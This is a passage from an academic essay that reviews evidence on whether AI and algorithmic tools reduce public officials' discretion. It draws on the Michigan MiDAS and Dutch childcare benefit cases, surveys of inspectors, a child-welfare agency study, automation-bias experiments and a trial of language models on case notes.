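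One of Goldsmith and Yang's examples supports only half of this. Brazil's environmental military police moved from face-to-face patrols to work guided by data and GPS, and commanders could follow officers' actions on digital dashboards. Accountability to superiors increased, but officers watched this closely may well have less freedom than before. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that monitoring can make officers distrust the technology. The outward shift they draw on a graph is still only a possibility. They say that their framework needs empirical testing, and suggest combining interviews with the records that city systems keep of approvals and overrides.

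### Two systems that went wrong

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' records, and if it found a discrepancy, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. A claimant who did not reply in time could receive a finding of fraud without any official considering the case, along with a demand for repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them.

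The people who designed and approved the rules had in effect decided these cases in advance. Fraud requires intent, but they had accepted a mismatch and an unanswered message as proof of it. The notices gave claimants little explanation. An administrative judge could reverse a finding, but only if the claimant learned of it and appealed.

Whether MiDAS counts as artificial discretion is debatable. It applied rules that people had written, so Zouridis and colleagues would probably not call it AI, but Covilla's definition includes such expert systems. The decision was nontrivial because it required working out whether a claimant meant to deceive. Under the functional definition, MiDAS exercised discretion and did it terribly, whereas McCann's definition implies that nobody exercised any.

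The two views would lead to different repairs. Suppose engineers had brought the error rate down to 3%, below that of human investigators. The machine would then do better on effectiveness in Young and colleagues' comparison, though equity and their other criteria would still count. McCann would still object that no one had considered whether the claimant lied. Both sides could welcome another use of AI in unemployment insurance. In a 2022 study listed on the Maxwell School's *Johannes Himmelreich* page, Young, Himmelreich and two colleagues used AI to look for administrative errors, so they were scrutinizing the agency's work.

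The Dutch case concerns childcare allowance, which is separate from the child benefit that the Social Insurance Bank calculates. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past files to score applications for risk. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but the system gave no reasons for the scores. Many other parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the model.

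People largely caused what followed. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance over minor mistakes, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials handled the files, but under this reading they had little room to make the repayment proportionate to the mistake. McCann would call this fettering, caused here by an interpretation of the law.

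The Dutch model is a clearer example of artificial discretion than MiDAS because it used machine learning to guide officials' attention, but it explains less of the harm. It also fails Schmitz and Bryson's test of verification, because an official who doesn't know the reason for a score cannot check it. Public registers of algorithms, like those in Amsterdam and Helsinki, might not have exposed the model. Goldsmith and Yang note that such registers are usually voluntary and often leave out fraud detection.

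Sarah Giest and Bram Klievink compared the two cases in *More than a Digital System* (2024), a study of how AI changes the role of bureaucrats. In both countries the technology changed officials' tasks and the structure of their organisations, but only Michigan tried to deal with fraud by replacing the officials altogether. The Dutch families suffered even though officials were involved, which counts against any proposal that relies mainly on keeping a human in the process.

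In both places, the state was eventually held accountable. In 2022 Michigan's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee had blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges. By then many families had been in debt for years, and an official who could explain a score or reduce a repayment would have helped them more than a resignation.

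## Whether AI shrinks officials' discretion: the evidence

Premises 2 to 4 are that people and machines can be compared task by task, that the result depends on how much discretion the task needs, and that AI speeds the move towards system-level bureaucracy. These are claims about what happens inside agencies, so evidence from officials at work can support or undermine them. To test them directly, researchers would sort tasks by how much discretion they need and measure whether people or machines do each one better. Researchers have mostly studied whether officials who work with software keep their freedom to decide. Their findings suggest that this depends at least as much on what an agency attaches to the software, such as payments or mandatory referrals, as on the task.

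Young, Himmelreich and two colleagues studied administrative errors in unemployment insurance. Their study is closer to premise 2 because it applies AI to a single task that an agency needs done. But it cannot test premise 3, because that would require tasks at several levels of discretion.

### How free officials feel

In *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats*, Wang, Xie and Li (2024) used a survey experiment to compare the effects of AI and humans in decision-making. AI reduced how much discretion officials felt they had, but made them more willing to implement the decision.

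The experiment also separated programmed decisions, which follow a routine, from non-programmed ones. AI reduced perceived discretion less when decisions were non-programmed. When decisions were programmed, AI strengthened officials' willingness to implement them and their sense that the decisions helped clients. Wang and colleagues cite Bullock's papers but take this distinction from the theorist Herbert Simon. It is close to the distinction between low and high discretion, and the results fit the advice to automate routine work first. However, the results concern how officials feel about AI, while premise 3 is about who performs better.

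De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority. Of the 549 in their sample, 82 used INSPECT, a system that turned an inspector's observations into a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

On paper, INSPECT sharply reduces discretion, but inspectors who used it reported only slightly less freedom than their colleagues. The correlation between using the system and perceived discretion was −0.11, so use accounted for about 1% of the variation. Once de Boer and Raaphorst controlled for how closely inspectors liked to follow rules, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), but they accepted it at 10%.

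INSPECT users also said that they enforced the law more strictly and took more account of colleagues' opinions, but they were neither more nor less inclined to explain the rules and weigh a business's circumstances. There is weak evidence that INSPECT users felt less free, and inspectors who felt freer were more inclined to explain the rules and weigh circumstances. But the survey found no significant evidence that INSPECT changed enforcement by making inspectors feel less free. This is why the article reports both that automation lowers perceived discretion and that there is no evidence for curtailment.

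The survey also measured perceived discretion with only one question, which asked whether working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move". An inspector could agree out of dislike for the policy and have no complaint about the software. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot establish cause. INSPECT also applied fixed rules and did not learn from data.

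De Boer and Raaphorst use Bullock's idea of task complexity to interpret their results. They suggest that automation does not affect the work of explaining rules to a particular business because that work is complex and uncertain. This explanation would fit premise 3, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not measure complexity, so their study does not test Bullock's framework.

### The charge of technological determinism

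De Boer and Raaphorst also criticise the earlier literature as deterministic. Technological determinism is the view that a technology's properties fix its social effects, whatever people do with it. Following a 2015 article by Aurélien Buffat, they apply this criticism to writing on the "curtailment thesis", which holds that automation reduces or removes the discretion of frontline staff. They argue that this work rests on the assumption that discretion will shrink or disappear once an organisation installs the technology.

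They cite Buffat, Bovens and Zouridis, and Zuurmond for the thesis, and do not name Bullock as a target of the charge. They list "artificial discretion" among the terms scholars have coined for technology that partly or fully replaces officials' discretion, so a reader might extend the charge to that concept. But they also cite Bullock's solo essay to support their own view that the question needs more evidence.

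Bullock, Young and Wang's 2020 paper contains a good reply to the charge of determinism. They ask how AI is "both changing and changed by" the form of a bureaucracy, and a strict determinist would not ask how that form changes AI. The 2019 statement that advances in AI "are accelerating" the shift to system-level bureaucracy is more open to the charge, though Young and colleagues still see managers as choosing which tasks to automate.

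The framework predicts AI's effects mainly from the type of task and accounts much less for how the rules and budgets around a tool change those effects. This milder version of the charge is harder to answer, and it is close to the objection from a long study of one child-welfare agency.

### Four tools in one child-welfare agency

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied an agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children. Over eight months from August 2019, Saxena observed 55 meetings, and the team interviewed 20 staff about four tools the agency used to make decisions.

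They describe artificial discretion as a framework that helps managers assess how AI differs from human discretion. They then object that several public administration studies offer a rich understanding of officials but treat algorithms as "peripheral end products" to which human discretion must adapt. The objection does not single out Young and colleagues.

The table gives the share of interviewees who said that each tool helped or harmed two parts of their discretion: their professional expertise and their ability to weigh competing values.

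| Tool | Use at the agency | Professional expertise | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | Scores a child's needs; sets foster parents' pay | 80% harmed | 75% harmed |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | Guides a team's discussion of trauma | 85% helped | 70% helped |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking tool | Decides which children go to a specialist team | 70% helped | 75% harmed |
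| Legal Permanency Status tool | Rates a child's current placement | 40% helped | 60% harmed |

These figures are rough, because there were only 20 interviewees and some percentages do not match the head counts printed beside them (18 people appear in places as 80%). The differences between the tools are large enough to remain despite these problems.

CANS began as a way for professionals to communicate about a child's mental health. The state later tied foster parents' pay to the score, reasoning that a child with greater needs costs more to look after. Caseworkers reassess each child every six months. If foster parents have helped a child recover, the score falls and so does their pay.

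Base pay for foster parents was low and good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers raised the scores to keep placements from collapsing. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged the practice, and new staff learned it from colleagues. Caseworkers could legitimately request an exceptional payment instead, but that took a supervisor's approval and time that few of them had. Because of the inflated scores, children were sent to therapy they did not need. One case manager described a therapist who kept asking a child why he was sad when he was not.

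The state had removed the caseworkers' formal freedom to set a payment, and they regained it by changing the data. CANS therefore curtailed discretion, but it also shifted some of it to the handling of data, where supervisors and courts would find it harder to see.

Staff used 7ei very differently. A team scores a child and the carers in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions, and then works out what might help. The tool makes no recommendations. Managers refused to combine the scores into a single index because they expected staff to manipulate it. They also paid for training and expert supervision to support the use of 7ei. Interviewees said the tool improved their judgment, but 11 also complained that it added to their workload.

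The anti-trafficking tool had both effects. Staff learned from it to notice warning signs, such as a teenager's unexplained money or electronics. But they had to refer any child with three lesser indicators or one serious one to a specialist team. One was a 12-year-old boy whose history of sexual trauma they had known about for years. The specialists complained of receiving large numbers of cases that did not need them.

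This is a problem for premise 2. Suppose a manager had followed Bullock and Young's advice and run a small trial of CANS against caseworkers' unaided assessments. If the scores in the trial didn't affect payments, caseworkers would have had no reason to inflate them, and CANS might have done well. Once the state tied money to the scores, the caseworkers' task would have changed from describing a child to negotiating a payment, and the trial result would no longer have applied, even though the software was the same.

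An agency could fix the comparison by testing a tool together with its real payments, deadlines and workloads, and by continuing to test after adoption. Young and colleagues' criterion of manageability allows for this. But the manager would be comparing two ways of running an office, which takes longer and costs more than comparing an official with a machine on one task.

The study also bears on premise 3. Bullock and Young class foster placement as a medium-discretion task and recommend decision support for it. CANS and 7ei both support decisions about foster children at the same agency, but staff thought that CANS damaged their judgment and 7ei improved it. The recommendation is therefore too broad for a manager to predict how a particular tool will affect staff's judgment.

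The case provides only limited evidence. None of the four tools resembles the machine learning that Bullock had in mind, and 7ei is close to a structured conversation. Most interviewees did not think of CANS or 7ei as algorithms until the interviewer prompted them. The ratings also record what staff thought about their own discretion, which may differ from what was good for the children. Staff often cited an outside study that linked 7ei to more stable placements, but only the programme director could find it.

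### Whether officials follow the machine

A programme director at the same agency worried about recent graduates who were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". Researchers call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice instead of looking for other evidence. If it were common, decision support would turn into automation without anyone choosing it, which would provide a mechanism for premise 4.

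Experiments have found little sign that AI shrinks officials' discretion. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested citizens in two studies and 1,345 civil servants in a third, and found no general tendency to defer to an algorithm. Citizens were more inclined to accept advice that matched a stereotype, but the civil servants were not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more cautious.

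Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crime scenarios each and collected 294 responses. In one scenario, robbers had attacked a cash machine, and a mock AI system recommended waiting for them either near the motorway, where officers expect such robbers to flee, or at a location away from it. Some officers also received a short explanation of the advice.

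Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional intuition, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations made no significant difference to trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they already thought, but even unexplained advice that went against intuition scored 4.7 out of 7 for trust, above the midpoint. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though the estimate was only just significant. Selten and colleagues cite Bullock for background and do not test the framework.

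The result about explanations has some later support. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing on retired officers and lay people. The combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. If an official stays in charge of hard cases, as proposed, an explanation may not help that official catch the machine's mistakes.

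In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed frontline officials who used algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they do what the computer suggests, so records of their decisions are a useful check on these accounts.

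Field records can look quite different from experimental results. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 field studies, Putri and Syahrina (2026) report that staff in Poland's public employment service overrode its profiling system in fewer than 4% of cases. The staff may have agreed with the system or found disagreeing too much trouble. An experiment could easily miss the pressure to go along if its participants have no queue of clients and no manager counting overrides.

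The same review describes a court system that prepared case files before hearings. Paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67% of the time without the system and 48% with it. This is the kind of comparison that premise 2 requires. The result also undermines the assumption that a machine's advice can only add to what an official knows.

### Whether agencies move towards system level

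To test premise 4 properly, researchers would need to follow many agencies over time, some with AI and some without. A 2021 study by Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels offers a partial substitute. They compared the police forces of Berlin and Amsterdam, which both used predictive policing systems to forecast where crime is likely. In Berlin the system became what they call an "algorithmic cage", which strengthened control from above. In Amsterdam it became an "algorithmic colleague", which left officers room to use their own judgment.

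If AI pushed every agency in the same direction, two forces with similar technology should not have diverged like this. The comparison therefore counts against the 2019 wording, that AI is accelerating a general shift, but much less against the 2020 wording, that AI "may act as an accelerant". It also supports the idea that the organisation changes the technology. Two forces are too few to show which outcome is more common.

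Discretion can also move to system builders while officers stay on the street. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed and observed staff in the Dutch police and found that data specialists also exercise discretion. A police force can therefore gain system-level bureaucrats without becoming a system-level bureaucracy, which is easy to miss when organizations are placed on a single scale from street-level to system-level.

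Putri and Syahrina offer the widest view. They do not cite Bullock, but they ask his question across five sectors:

- Employment services had moved furthest towards system level, with the greatest loss of frontline discretion.
- In welfare and public health, software narrowed discretion, and staff used what remained mainly on exceptional cases.
- In administrative work such as licensing, and in the courts, software prepared cases and people kept the final decision.
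- In policing, discretion continued much as before.

Putri and Syahrina attribute the pattern to how standardised the decisions already were. This supports premise 3, which also implies that automation will be greatest where officials sort people into set categories. But findings differ across the employment studies. Swedish officials said they had become operators of the system, whereas Portuguese counsellors kept most of their discretion, partly because their system was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010.

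The evidence is also unevenly spread. Thirteen of the 21 studies concern welfare and health, while only one concerns policing and one the courts. The policing study is really about systems that advise on national security. Nineteen of the studies come from richer countries, including six from Sweden, and the other two are from China and Chile. The review searched one database, Scopus, and included only open-access articles in English. It includes the studies by Saxena and Snow, so it does not independently confirm them.

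### Has the 2019 view of difficult tasks dated?

Most of these studies examined fixed rules, scoring tools or mock systems. Young and colleagues likewise wrote before language models could read a case file and discuss it, and they left difficult tasks to people partly because of AI's weaknesses at the time.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues, including Saxena, tried newer tools on this kind of work in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). A large Canadian child-welfare agency feared that it was supervising some families for too long, so the researchers used language models to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's plan. The models could signal that a case was progressing or had drifted, but they failed to detect developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, which were the ones staff most wanted help with.

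This seems to be only limited support for the 2019 division of labour, because the main model was Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The researchers chose a model they could run locally because the files were so sensitive. The model's failures are some evidence of the limits of the models an agency could safely use at the time, but very little of what the best models can do now.

Those models have improved quickly. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It concerns skills for AI research and development, much of which is software work.

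The 2019 view is out of date as a general account of what machines can do, because it described systems that, unlike current models, could not discuss a case file. Bullock and Young expected the boundary of what machines can do to move, so this change is more a reason to update the framework's table than to reject the framework.

Success on software tasks does not measure administrative judgment. Tests can show whether a program works, but when officials take a child into care, nobody learns what would have happened if the child had stayed at home. The evidence lacks a trial in which current models and experienced officials judge the same difficult cases.

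Even that trial would have to deal with missing information. Saxena and colleagues heard repeatedly that families see caseworkers as agents of the state and often withhold information from them. One case manager refused to treat a teenager's boyfriend as a sign of trafficking because she knew the girl and had spent a long time earning her trust. A more capable model given only the girl's file would still have lacked what the case manager had learned from her.
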